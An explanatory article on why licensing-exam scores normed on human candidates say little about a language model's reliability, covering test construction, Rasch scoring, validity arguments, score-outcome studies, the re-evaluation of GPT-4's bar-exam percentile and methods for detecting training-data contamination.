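# Why exam scores normed on humans mislead about machine reliability

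## How exam scores work for people

Licensing bodies use standardised professional exams to decide who may practise medicine, nursing, law and similar occupations. Test designers write the questions for people, try them out on people, and interpret each score by comparing it with other people's scores. In recent years AI developers have also given these exams to language models, computer programs that produce text, and the best models now score near the top. Many people take those scores as grounds for trusting a model with professional work. That trust is about reliability, or how consistently a system gives correct output on the tasks people use it for. An exam does not measure reliability directly. A human candidate's score is a fair clue to it because examiners already know a great deal about how human candidates go wrong, but a model may go wrong in other ways.

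Suppose a clinic has to decide whether to let a vendor's model answer patients. The model answered about 95% of the questions correctly on exams that doctors take to enter a specialty. For a doctor, that would be an outstanding result. How much it shows about the model depends on why it is informative about a doctor, which test theory helps explain.

### Building the exam

Doctors in the United States must pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which comes in stages called Steps. The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME, 2026) describes how it builds exams of this kind. Staff and outside experts first write a blueprint that sets out what the exam will measure and what conclusion about a learner the score should support. Committee members, drawn from a pool of more than 400 physicians, medical teachers and other health professionals, then write questions in their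 own fields. The committees revise and approve each question, sometimes over several rounds.

After experts approve a question, NBME places it, unscored, in the exams of real candidates, and its statisticians study the answers. They check whether the question was unexpectedly hard or easy, and whether it separates candidates who understand the subject well from those who understand it less well. Questions with good data go into the scored versions of the exam, which NBME assembles to be about equally difficult. Committees keep reviewing the questions after that and eventually retire them, according to NBME's *Journey of an Item* (2026).

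The Sheriff of Sodium's *How is the three-digit USMLE score calculated?* (2020), a post on a physician's blog, estimated that about 60 of the roughly 300 questions on Step 2 Clinical Knowledge (Step 2 CK), or a fifth of the test, were unscored trial questions for future exams.

Test designers call a single question an item. The simplest measure of an item's difficulty is the share of a group that answers it correctly, so a higher "difficulty" figure means an easier item. The figure depends on the group as much as on the question. In a sample NBME report for medical schools, the same 100 items have an average difficulty of 0.83 at one school and 0.78 among first-time takers of Step 1. The school's students are eight points ahead of the wider group in one content area but one point behind in another.

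Test makers try items on people and throw out those that fail to separate candidates, including any that everyone gets right, as the learning scientist Roschelle explains in *Stop Judging AI Using Human Exams*. A medical exam made this way will have few questions on things every medical graduate knows. With human candidates, it makes sense to leave those questions out.

### Pass marks and percentiles

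A count of correct answers means little without a comparison. The glossary of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) distinguishes two kinds. A criterion-referenced interpretation compares the score with a defined standard, such as a pass mark. A norm-referenced interpretation compares it with the results of a particular group of people, called the norm group. A percentile rank is a norm-referenced score that gives the percentage of the norm group who scored lower.

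A candidate can meet the exam's standard and still score near the bottom of the group. In USMLE's *Step 2 CK Score Report* (2026), a sample report, the candidate scores 219 on a scale from 1 to 300 and passes, because the pass mark is 218. But recent first-time candidates from accredited US and Canadian medical schools average 250, with a standard deviation of 15, so 219 is about two standard deviations below the average. In the norm table from USMLE (2024), only 4% of such candidates scored below 220.

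A score's percentile also depends on how well the norm group performs. The group's average on Step 2 CK rose from 247 in 2021–22 to 249 in 2023–24 and 250 the year after, so a candidate who scores 240 ranks a little lower each year. The ranking depends too on who is in the group, which leaves out people repeating the exam and graduates of schools in the rest of the world.

Setting a pass mark also takes a good deal of knowledge about people, even though there is no quota and everyone could pass. *How is the USMLE passing score set?* (The Sheriff of Sodium, 2024) describes the modified Angoff procedure that NBME uses. Judges picture a minimally competent examinee and estimate how often that person would answer each question correctly. They share their opinions and see how real candidates did on each question. The average of their estimates is the provisional pass mark. If an exam had three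 questions and the judges settled on 80%, 60% and 40%, the provisional mark would be 60%.

A committee then weighs other evidence. According to USMLE's *No change to minimum passing standard for Step 1* (2024), the committee left the Step 1 standard unchanged in December 2024 after reviewing recommendations from panels of outside physicians and educators, surveys of groups such as licensing officials and examinees, trends in candidates' performance, and figures on the precision of the scores.

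The passing mark can be lower than an outsider would guess. The Sheriff of Sodium calculated that getting around 57% of items correct was enough to pass Step 2 CK at the time. Nobody takes this to mean that a doctor who passes will be wrong about four patients in ten. The judges have in mind a medical student near the end of training, and they know from experience that such a person can do much that the questions don't test. A program that scores 57%, or even 95%, doesn't come with that background.

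### Why hard questions can stand in for easy ones

Candidates often answer different sets of questions, so test designers need a way to put people and items on one scale. The Rasch model, which takes its name from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, does this with a single formula:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

P is the chance that a test-taker answers an item correctly, and exp is the exponential function. Ability and difficulty are both measured in logits, and P depends only on the difference between them. When they are equal, exp(0) is 1 and P is one half.

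Take a strong candidate with an ability of 2. On an easy item, with a difficulty of −2, the gap is 4. Since exp(−4) is about 0.018, the chance of a correct answer is 1/1.018, or 98%. On an item of difficulty 0 the gap is 2, exp(−2) is about 0.135, and the chance is 88%. On a hard item of difficulty 2 there is no gap and the chance is 50%. A middling candidate, with an ability of 0, does worse on all three:

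| Item difficulty | Chance at ability 2 | Chance at ability 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (easy) | 98% | 88% |
| 0 (medium) | 88% | 50% |
| 2 (hard) | 50% | 12% |

Both columns fall in the same order. The Rasch model assumes that people differ in how much they know but that the same questions are harder for everyone. A candidate may still miss an easy question occasionally (the strong one misses about 2 in 100), but the model cannot represent someone who regularly gets the hard questions right and the easy ones wrong.

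This lets an examiner use results on hard items to predict results on easy ones. Suppose the examiner asks only items of difficulty 2 and the candidate gets half of them right. The estimate of ability is then 2, and the formula gives a 98% success rate on easy items that the examiner never asked. We can expect this to work for people because students learn the basics first, and the advanced material builds on them. For example, a doctor who can manage a rare adrenal tumour has already dealt with ordinary high blood pressure.

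The US nursing licence exam, the NCLEX, relies on this reasoning. After every answer, the computer re-estimates the candidate's ability and picks the next item to match. The National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), which runs the NCLEX, also runs a Canadian practical-nurse exam that aims for items the candidate has a 50/50 chance of answering correctly (NCSBN, 2021). A strong and a weak candidate can therefore both get about half their questions right, but the strong candidate's questions are harder. Strong candidates see fewer easy items because these "tell little about a high performing candidate's ability" (NCLEX, *Computerized Adaptive Testing (CAT)*). For most candidates, the test stops once the computer determines with 95% certainty that their ability is above or below the passing standard. For registered nurses that standard is 0.00 logits (NCSBN, *Number of Candidates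 Taking the NCLEX Examination and Percent Passing*, 2025), so a nurse who only just passes has an even chance of correctly answering an item with a difficulty of 0 logits.

Easy items add little to the ability estimate. In the Rasch model, an item contributes information equal to P × (1 − P), where P is the person's chance of answering correctly. That is 0.25 when the chance is 50% and about 0.018 when it is about 98%, so one question at the 50% level gives as much information as about fourteen of the easy ones. The standard error of the estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, which comes to 0.2 logits after 100 questions at the 50% level and about 0.75 after 100 easy ones.

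A few hundred questions can represent a whole field. By the Sheriff of Sodium's account, Step 2 CK would have had 240 questions without its trial items. USMLE gives the endocrine system 3–7% of the exam, which at that length is somewhere between 7 and 17 questions for diabetes, thyroid disease and the rest of the specialty. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* quotes Daniel Koretz, a Harvard professor of educational assessment, who says that perhaps the most basic principle of achievement testing is that a score reflects "a small sample of behavior" and is valuable for what it lets an examiner conclude about the whole subject.

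The Rasch model simplifies by assuming that every item separates stronger from weaker candidates equally well, which real items don't. It also ignores guessing, although a candidate who picks at random among five options will be right a fifth of the time. More complex models add terms for both. Difficulty estimates may also become outdated. Gorham (2005), in *Examining Changes in Item Difficulty Estimates Across Years*, noted that some nursing items were still in use with ten-year-old estimates that nobody had checked against later candidates' answers. Still, the model is accurate enough for people with similar training that licensing bodies can build exams on it.

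### Validity, and two meanings of reliability

Validity is a property of a particular interpretation of a test's scores, not of the test itself, so one exam can have both a well-supported interpretation and a baseless one. NCME defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a specific interpretation of scores for a given use. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main American guidance on the subject, published by AERA, APA and NCME, rejects the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" as incorrect.

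USMLE, for instance, describes Step 2 CK as an assessment of the knowledge a doctor needs to care for patients under supervision. Step 3 covers unsupervised practice. Residency programmes, which train new doctors in a specialty, also use the scores to choose among applicants. This use needs its own evidence. USMLE advises against choosing on small score differences alone and suggests also looking at course grades and faculty evaluations. Under the *Standards*, whoever proposes a new interpretation has to supply the evidence for it. The exam's makers have validated it for doctors. Letting a program answer patients because it did well on the exam relies on a new interpretation of the score, so the clinic and the vendor, rather than the exam's makers, have to supply the evidence.

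Test designers use the word "reliability" in a different sense, to mean how consistent a test-taker's scores would be across different versions of the test. By USMLE's figures, if the candidate who scored 219 retook the exam repeatedly with fresh questions, without learning or forgetting anything, the new score would fall within 8 points of 219 two-thirds of the time. That range, 211 to 227, includes the pass mark, so this candidate might well have failed with different questions.

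A test can produce very consistent scores that have no bearing on anyone's work. Suppose a hospital gives its nursing applicants a 200-question quiz on capital cities. A second quiz on different countries would rank the applicants in nearly the same order, because those who know capitals would still know them. A test designer would rightly call the quiz reliable, but the hospital would have learned nothing about which applicants draw up the right dose on a night shift.

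Even on a relevant exam, a reliable score doesn't mean the test-taker can be relied on to answer correctly. Someone who scores exactly 95% on ten versions in a row has perfectly consistent scores, but has also got one question in twenty wrong every time. The consistency figure doesn't show whether those errors are harmless slips or dangerous advice.

### Giving the exam to a language model

Developers make a language model by training a program on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then training it further to follow instructions and answer questions. To give it an exam, an evaluator enters each question and its answer options as text, the program generates a reply, and the evaluator compares the chosen option with the answer key. The result is a share of correct answers, such as the clinic's 95%. To turn that figure into a percentile or a pass, the evaluator has to borrow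 a norm table or a pass mark from the human exam. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that OpenAI made such a comparison in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, setting the model's results on American admission tests and other exams beside the distribution of human scores.

The item difficulties, the norm table and the judges' idea of a minimally competent examinee all come from people. Sühr and colleagues compare giving such tests to machines with putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a number may appear on the display even though the robot has no pulse. Roschelle makes the more modest point that trying items on people guarantees nothing about any other kind of test-taker.

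The robot arm comparison probably overstates the problem for a licensing exam. A correct answer about a drug dose is correct whether a person or a model gives it, and a model that scored 95% did answer those questions correctly. But the clinic cannot presume, as it would with a person, that the model also knows what the exam left out, including easier questions and most of endocrinology. That presumption depends on the exam questions working the same way for people and models, which specialists call measurement invariance. No amount of data from human candidates can establish this for a model.

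## The assumptions between a high score and trust

The vendor tells the clinic that the model can answer patients because it scored about 95%. The figure comes from *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, in which García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026) gave several models Spain's 2026 entry exams for specialist training. The best result was 795 correct answers out of 839. Even if the clinic accepts the figure, its reasoning from that score to a decision about patients can go wrong in several places.

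### From the score to the decision

The psychometrician Michael Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, proposed a method for checking claims of this kind. Whoever wants to use a score writes out the whole argument, from the test-taker's answers to the final use, along with the assumptions it needs. Then they ask how plausible each part is. In the version that Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, explain to medical educators, the argument has four steps. For the clinic they come out roughly like this:

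1. Scoring: the model chose the correct option on about 95% of the exam questions.
2. Generalization: so it would do about as well on other questions from the same subjects.
3. Extrapolation: so it would answer real patients about as well as a doctor with that score.
4. Decision: so the clinic should let it answer patients.

Scoring is the safest step in a multiple-choice exam, because a computer just compares each chosen option with the answer key. But a count of correct answers doesn't show how bad the wrong ones were. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Sun, Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Japan's medical licensing exams, which GPT-4 passed, but on which language models sometimes picked options that a doctor must never choose. A percentage score treats such a choice the same as getting an enzyme's name wrong.

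Generalizing from an exam score to the whole subject requires the questions to be a fair sample of that subject. Test makers use a blueprint to cover the topics fairly, but they leave out questions that every human candidate would get right. The sample is therefore fair only for a test-taker who would also get those questions right.

Extrapolating from exam questions to real patients requires a bigger assumption. An exam question sets out the relevant facts clearly and offers a few possible answers, one of them correct. A patient might write that her chest has felt funny since she started her new tablets, without saying which ones. Someone has to ask her, and to realise that the problem may be urgent. Sun and colleagues ask readers to imagine a practice that wants to hire a junior doctor, "Dr. Alex Ivy", who has excellent results on the US licensing exam. A sensible practice would want to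 know more than Dr. Ivy's exam results before hiring.

Even if the model performs well with real patients, it doesn't follow that the clinic should use it. Cook and Hatala give the example of the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer. Its results are consistent and strongly associated with the disease, but doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening because too many healthy men get a high reading and then an unnecessary biopsy, and treating the cancers that screening finds often doesn't help. The clinic likewise has to consider how much harm a wrong answer would do, who would catch it, and what its patients do now. If they wait three weeks for a reply, an imperfect model may still be an improvement.

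### What examiners take for granted about people

Cook and Hatala advise putting the most effort into the most doubtful assumptions. For the clinic, the most doubtful ones are about the test-taker. Examiners rarely state these assumptions because they are roughly true of any person who takes the exam.

One assumption is that the candidate hasn't seen the questions before. Exam boards keep live questions secret and retire old ones. Human memory is also limited, so a student who got hold of ten thousand old questions might find it easier to learn the medicine than to memorise them all. The assumption fails when people cheat or pass on questions they remember. A language model has trained on a large part of the public internet, including many practice questions, so the clinic can't assume that the exam questions are new to it.

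Examiners also expect people to master easy things before hard ones, as the Rasch model assumes and medical training encourages. But a dermatologist twenty years out of medical school may be superb on rare rashes and out of date on childhood vaccines. People can predict that gap and take their children elsewhere for vaccinations, but gaps are much harder to work around when nobody knows where they are.

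Trusting a high score also assumes that related skills come together. A doctor who knows the right dose can normally also read a chart, do the arithmetic and notice that the patient is short of breath. USMLE's *New Study* (2023) cites earlier research that linked licensing exam results to specialty exam results, ratings of clinical performance and later disciplinary action. The connection is loose, though, and most people have met a doctor who knew a lot but couldn't explain it. The United Kingdom doesn't rely on it. Sun and colleagues describe how British medical students take a multiple-choice test of applied knowledge and a separate assessment in which they respond to situations from medical practice.

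People also usually have some sense of what they don't know. A doctor who is unsure can look the answer up, ask a colleague or refer the patient, but in an exam she has to guess. This is part of why a doctor who scores 95% doesn't give bad advice to one patient in twenty, because in practice she would have stopped to check on many of the questions she missed. Doctors can be overconfident, though, and the mistakes they feel sure about are especially dangerous because they see no reason to check them. The clinic needs to know how many of the model's wrong answers would come with a warning, which the 95% score doesn't measure.

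Finally, examiners assume that behaviour is fairly stable. A doctor who knows on Monday that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy will still know it on Thursday, however the patient words the question. People become less dependable when they are tired, ill or drunk, and they forget things over the years. A model doesn't get tired, but Sun and colleagues point out that even subtle changes in the wording of a request can affect a model's performance, and the vendor may also replace the model with a new version.

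Cook and Hatala accept that in practice everyone relies on evidence about a test's validity from other groups and settings, and then has to judge how much the differences matter. Nearly all the evidence from American medical students probably applies to Canadian ones, but a clinic that uses the test to assess a language model has to check all five assumptions again.

### How well exam scores predict people's work

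All this assumes that exam scores are related to how well people do their jobs. Doctors with higher scores do perform better, but the differences are small.

In the best-known recent study, Norcini and colleagues matched the USMLE scores of more than 1,750 family physicians and general internists with records of nearly 200,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania. Patients whose doctors had higher scores were less likely to die in hospital and went home slightly sooner. Each standard deviation increase in a doctor's average score was associated with 5.5% lower odds of death.

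Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, reanalysed the same data with a statistical model that separates differences between doctors from differences between hospitals. Their sample had 150,907 patients, 1,744 doctors and 170 hospitals. Each standard deviation increase in exam score was associated with 6% lower odds of death (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%).

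The absolute effect is small. About 27 of every 1,000 patients in the sample died in hospital. Cutting the odds of death by 6% lowers that to about 25, so a doctor who scored one standard deviation higher would lose one or two fewer patients per thousand. Abulela and colleagues attributed about 12% of the variation in mortality to differences between hospitals and 5% to differences between doctors, and the exam score can account for only part of that 5%.

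Another obvious weakness of the two analyses is that researchers at NBME, one of the organisations behind the exam, took part in both. The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024), a critique of the Norcini study, objects that outsiders can't repeat the work because they don't have the scores. It also objects to crediting each outcome to a single doctor, when a hospital patient may depend on emergency staff, specialists, radiologists and whoever is on call. In the same statistical model, having a female doctor was associated with 18% lower odds of death, a much larger effect than the exam score had, so other differences between doctors may be influencing the result. And since residency programmes select on USMLE scores, high scorers may simply get better training and jobs.

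Some of these objections apply less strongly to *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024). The study covered 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, doctors who specialise in treating hospital patients, whom Norcini and colleagues had left out. The data came from 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people, and the analysis adjusted for the hospital where each doctor worked. The exam this time was the one for certification in internal medicine.

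Seven-day mortality was 8.0% lower among patients of doctors in the top quarter of exam scores than among patients of those in the bottom quarter. Overall seven-day mortality was 3.5%, so the gap is about three deaths per 1,000 stays. Readmissions within seven days were 9.3% lower. By thirty days, the relative gap in mortality had shrunk to 3.5%, and there was no clear difference in readmissions. High scorers also called in specialists 2.4% more often. This might mean they were better at recognising when they needed help, though there are other possible reasons.

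Gray and colleagues also looked at the ratings that residency programmes gave the same doctors at the end of their training. These ratings had no detectable association with any of the outcomes. A written exam predicted patients' survival better than the judgement of people who had seen these doctors at work, which is probably the best argument for taking exam scores seriously.

A later study of more experienced doctors gave a similar figure. The American Board of Internal Medicine's *Higher Scores on the LKA Associated with Reduced Post-Hospitalization Death and Readmissions* (2025) reports that patients of doctors in the top quarter on the board's continuing test of medical knowledge had an 8% lower risk of death in the first seven days. In Britain, *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* linked poor results on two postgraduate medical exams with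 later sanctions against doctors.

The evidence for lawyers is weaker. David Faigman, a law school dean, and Richard Trachok, who chaired Nevada's board of bar examiners, summarise a study of that state's exam in Nevada Lawyer's *Bar Exam News* (2023). The researchers invited 1,414 lawyers with one to five years of experience, and 37% took part. Supervisors, colleagues and judges rated them on analysis, legal understanding, spotting relevant facts, organising work and writing. Multiple-choice scores had a "negligible, although positive" relationship with the ratings. The written parts did no better overall, and only the judges' ratings correlated modestly with them.

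Bar exams may still be useful. The lawyers named their own raters, and few people nominate a supervisor who thinks badly of them. A study of about 500 lawyers might also miss an effect as small as the ones in medicine, where researchers had data on hundreds of thousands of hospital stays. Still, Faigman and Trachok concluded that the profession had been wrong to rely on the exam as its only test of competence.

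The doctors and lawyers in these studies had also all qualified. They had a degree and a pass, and the doctors had years of hospital training. Among such people, a higher score goes with slightly better work, at least in medicine. But most of our trust in a doctor rests on what the high and low scorers have in common. The studies can't show how much a high score means in someone without that background, because such a person isn't allowed to treat patients.

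### What a licence adds to the exam

Some of those common features exist because licensing bodies require them. Foreign medical graduates, for example, must complete several years of accredited residency in the United States as well as pass exams, according to a Lincoln Daily News report on a study comparing the patients of foreign-trained and US-trained internists. Senior doctors watch residents with patients and step in when something goes wrong, so they will normally notice a resident who knows every guideline but can't tell which patient on the ward is getting worse.

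Faigman and Trachok call law the only profession or trade in the country that requires no training or apprenticeship before people practise. Nevada's supreme court has since decided that exam results aren't enough, even for people. In May 2025 it approved a new licensing scheme under which aspiring lawyers will work with clients under supervision (Weatherford, 2025, *Nevada's New Bar Exam Trades Rote Memorization for Real-World Lawyering*).

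Licensing bodies also check an applicant's character, including any criminal record or past dishonesty. Once licensed, professionals remain answerable for their work. A patient can sue a doctor, and a medical board can take away the doctor's licence. Doctors know this, which gives them a reason to be careful that is separate from their medical knowledge.

A model has no licence to lose, so responsibility has to fall on people or companies. A judge sanctioned three American lawyers who cited cases that an AI system had invented. But it isn't always so clear who will be held responsible. Sühr and colleagues worry that describing models in human terms will help companies shift the blame onto the models. They mention a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old, in which Character.AI argued that its chatbot's output was protected speech.

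If a clinic wants a model to do a doctor's job, an exam score is not enough. The clinic also needs some equivalent of a doctor's supervised years, and it needs to know who will be responsible when one of the model's answers harms a patient.

### Two arguments against using human exams

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it emphasized the model's exam results, including a reported 90th-percentile score on the bar exam. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023) called this "the wrong answer to the wrong question" in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*.

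Narayanan and Kapoor's first concern was possible contamination, meaning that exam questions or close copies of them were in the model's training data. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. They tested the model on easy problems from Codeforces, a site that hosts programming contests. It regularly solved problems from before 5 September 2021 and none from after 12 September. The problems can hardly have become that much harder in a week, so GPT-4 had probably memorised at least part of the earlier solutions. Narayanan and Kapoor couldn't run the same test on the professional exams because they knew of no clean way to sort those questions by date.

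In Kane's terms, contamination breaks the generalization step, because a score on familiar questions is a poor guide to the score on unfamiliar ones. A new, secret exam would fix that, but it wouldn't fix another problem Narayanan and Kapoor raised, which is that bar exam questions are more like each other than like a lawyer's actual work. A model trained on thousands of old questions may therefore do well on new ones without being equally good at the job. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that professional exams give too much weight to subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at, and too little to practical skills.

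The exams neglect practical skills for human candidates too. This matters less with people because those who have the knowledge tend to have the practical skills as well, and supervised training catches many of those who don't. The gap is a much bigger problem for a machine without those two safeguards.

Parts of the article are dated. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that models could pass exams with fairly shallow reasoning, and cited a business-school question that an earlier version of ChatGPT got wrong when small details were changed. A reader reported that GPT-4 answered the question correctly every time, and models have become much more capable since. But the objection that exam questions resemble each other doesn't depend on how capable the model is. It also still looks right to test models on tasks that professionals really do, and to study professionals who use the tools at work, as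 Narayanan and Kapoor advised.

Sühr and colleagues make the more basic objection that reading a model's score on a human test as a measurement of a human trait is an "ontological error", a mistake about what kind of thing one is dealing with. Psychologists can't observe a trait such as open-mindedness directly, so they infer it from how people's answers vary together. They use a sample of people to work out how strongly each question reflects the trait. A model's answers may vary for quite different reasons.

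Their worked example comes from a personality test that asks people how far they agree that they are "inventive" and find clever ways to do things. The strength of the link between a question and a trait is called a loading, and its square is the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains. Earlier research on 470 people had found a loading of 0.60 between this question and open-mindedness, so the trait explained 36% of the variation. Sühr and colleagues gave the whole test to GPT-4 a hundred times and treated each run as a separate person. The loading was 0.25, so open-mindedness explained only about 6% of the variation, and two other traits had loadings of nearly the same size. GPT-4's answers therefore varied mainly for reasons other than the trait the question was supposed to measure.

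A model can also easily look human on such a test. People's average scores on the five traits lie near the middle of the scale, between 2.89 and 3.66 out of 5. Some questions are scored in reverse, so a program that ignores the questions and gives the same reply to all of them can also average near the middle.

This argument is persuasive about personality tests, but how far it applies to licensing exams is less clear. The experiment used one model that is now old, and Sühr and colleagues accept that treating repeated runs as a population is debatable. More importantly, a personality question, unlike one about a drug dose, has no correct answer, so the reply is useful only as a sign of a trait. The argument does rule out treating the 95% as proof that the model has a doctor's competence and everything that implies.

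### Predicting without measuring

An exam score could predict how well a model will answer patients even if it measures no human trait in the model. The Sheriff of Sodium suggests that researchers could probably have found the same link with patient outcomes using doctors' college grades in organic chemistry or the average incomes of their birthplaces. Neither measures clinical skill, but if the link existed, it would still help predict the outcomes. The supervisors' ratings in the study by Gray and colleagues, by contrast, were meant to measure competence but predicted none of the outcomes.

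So the clinic needs to know whether models with higher exam scores give patients better answers, and how good the answers are at a score of 95%, but it doesn't have to settle what the score measures. Researchers can answer both questions by giving models with a range of exam scores the same realistic patient messages and asking doctors to mark the replies without knowing which model wrote them.

A strong correlation in such a study would help the clinic choose between models. Sühr and colleagues accept that test results are useful for ranking models, although they say the rankings are only stable among models with the same training data. They are more sceptical about the scores themselves. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image-recognition tests from scratch, the models stayed in much the same order but their accuracy changed considerably. The best model on the vendor's list could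 still give dangerous advice too often. To rule that out, the clinic needs the model's error rate on its own patients' questions.

A 2014 study by Norcini and colleagues linked foreign-trained doctors' exam scores with deaths among their patients about a decade later. A clinic can't gather the same kind of evidence about a model, because the vendor will have replaced the model many times within ten years. But models are far easier to test than doctors, who can't retake the same exam night after night without remembering the questions. The clinic could give the model several thousand old patient messages, with the names removed, and repeat the test as often as it liked before any patient saw a reply.

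## Checking how the model's score was obtained

Before considering patients, the clinic can ask how the 95% score was obtained. Claims about models' exam scores have gone wrong at this stage before, and the best-documented case involves an exam for lawyers.

### GPT-4's 90th percentile

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a mock version of the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers, and had placed in roughly the top tenth of candidates. Newspapers and legal scholars repeated the claim widely. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Martinez tried to trace its source.

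OpenAI's technical report explains how it worked out most of its percentiles, but not the one for the bar exam. OpenAI can't have used an official table, because the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, doesn't publish percentiles, and the states almost always report only pass rates. A footnote in a draft paper by the team that gave GPT-4 the exam mentions a possible source, an online percentile chart from a recent exam. The best-known charts online came from Illinois, whose own exam was similar at the time. On the Illinois chart for February 2019, a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile, and GPT-4 scored 298.

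The trouble is that most people who take a bar exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. On the latest July chart from Illinois, GPT-4's score was at about the 68th percentile. Even that group is weaker than it might be, since nearly a quarter of July candidates nationally are repeating the exam. Martinez therefore also estimated GPT-4's rank among first-time candidates, and then among those who passed:

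| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

(The paper's abstract gives 48th instead of 45th for the whole exam in the last row.)

GPT-4's score is the same in every row. To see how it can fall so far, it helps to follow the calculation for the last two rows. First-time candidates average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half, and examiners scale the written half to match, so their average total should be about 287.6. Nobody publishes the spread of first-time scores, but Martinez could work it out from the pass rate by assuming that scores follow a bell curve:

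standard deviation = (pass mark − average) / z

Here z is the point on a standard bell curve where the share of the curve below it equals the share of people who fail the exam. It is negative when most people pass. If GPT-4 ranks at the 62nd percentile, the standard deviation is about 34 points, and GPT-4's score is only 0.3 standard deviations above the average.

Out of every 100 first-time candidates on that curve, GPT-4 scores higher than 62, but about 30 of those 62 scored below 270, the usual pass mark. Among the remaining 70 or so, GPT-4 scores higher than about 32, or roughly 45%.

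The overall rank also hides a large gap between GPT-4's scores on the two halves of the exam, 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half. The written score is a little below the average for first-time candidates, and few people who pass the exam score that low on the written half. Anyone hiring a lawyer would probably care more about that half, since it looks more like legal work.

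These ranks are estimates. Martinez assumed that first-time candidates' scores are as spread out as those of July candidates in general, which may not be true, and real scores never follow a bell curve exactly. A high rank on this exam is also less impressive than it sounds, because lawyers gain little by scoring above the pass mark. Still, only very strange data would put GPT-4 back in the top tenth of first-time candidates. The claim that it passed is much safer, since it scored 28 points above the pass mark. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates, so the improvement was real and large.

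### Instructions and marking

Martinez also checked the score itself. Over 50 runs of the multiple-choice half, GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the questions correctly, close to the original team's 75.7%.

The wording of the instructions, known as the prompt, made more difference. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when the only instruction before each item was "Please answer the following question", and 79.5% when it was given detailed instructions and several worked examples. Among people who passed the exam, those scores are at about the 48th and 82nd percentiles. A few more correct answers can move a test-taker past a third of the candidates because so many of them score close to the middle.

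Which score is relevant depends on the instructions the product uses. The higher score applies if the product always adds the detailed instructions, but a vendor who tunes the instructions for an exam and then sells the model with different ones has not tested the product it sells.

There are also doubts about how the written half of the bar exam was marked. Official graders are trained, follow a detailed guide for each essay, and practise on 30 sample essays until they agree. The team that tested GPT-4 reported no such guide and compared its essays with good answers published by the state of Maryland. The graders were lawyers on the team with no reported training in marking bar exams. At first they knew they were marking GPT-4's work, although independent lawyers later gave blinded samples equal or higher marks. If the essays deserved 9 points less, GPT-4's rank on the written half would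 drop from the 42nd percentile to the 24th among first-time candidates, and to below the 5th among those who passed.

### Questions the model has seen before

Contamination can happen without any intention to cheat. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) describe several ways test material can get into a model's training data. A program that gathers web pages for training may collect the test file itself, or blog posts and teaching materials that work through the questions. Developers may later train the model on sets of questions and answers that resemble the test. Someone might also include the test deliberately to raise the score.

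*Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a model may also have read the document a question was based on without seeing the question itself. This is hard to object to in a medical exam, because a model that has read the guideline on treating high blood pressure has done what we ask of students. The worry is a model that recognises one question but can't answer the next one on the same subject.

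Leaked questions inflate a score of 95% most if the model has memorised the answer to every one of them. All its mistakes are then on the other questions. If a fifth of the exam had leaked, the model got 75 out of every 80 new questions right, or about 94%. If half had leaked, the figure is 90%, and if four-fifths had leaked, it is 75%. A few leaked questions would therefore hardly change the clinic's estimate of the model's accuracy, but with half the exam leaked, the error rate on new questions would be 10%, twice what the score suggests.

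The most direct test is to search the training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) cuts each question into overlapping 50-character pieces, one starting at each word, and looks for every piece in a large body of text. A question is clean if less than 20% of its pieces turn up, suspicious from 20% to 80%, and dirty at 80% or more. For example, a question with 40 pieces is dirty if 34 of them (85%) appear anywhere in the text.

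Searching a model's training data for the test questions finds copies, but *Excess Separability* cites research showing that reworded questions can escape such searches and still raise scores. The search also requires access to the training data, which companies generally don't disclose for their commercial models.

Outsiders therefore have to look for signs of contamination in a model's behaviour. One method is to hide a wrong answer option, tell the model which option is correct, and ask it to write out the missing one. An exact match suggests that the model has seen the question before, because the wording of a wrong answer is usually hard to guess. Some options are easier, though. If three of them are sodium, potassium and calcium, the fourth may well be magnesium. Another method is to reword the question without changing its meaning. If accuracy drops sharply, the model may have been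 relying on familiar wording, or the new version may be less clear.

A neater test uses the order of the questions. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so evaluators can compare the probability it gives an exam file in the published order with those it gives the same file in 99 random orders. If the model wasn't trained on the file, the published order should be no more likely than the others to get the highest probability, so there is only a 1 in 100 chance that it will. The test requires access to the model's probabilities, and it won't detect a handful of leaked questions scattered over different websites.

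A negative result on any of these tests is weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on the exam questions. According to *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), studies have found that training text can leave only faint statistical traces in modern models, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has seen a given text.

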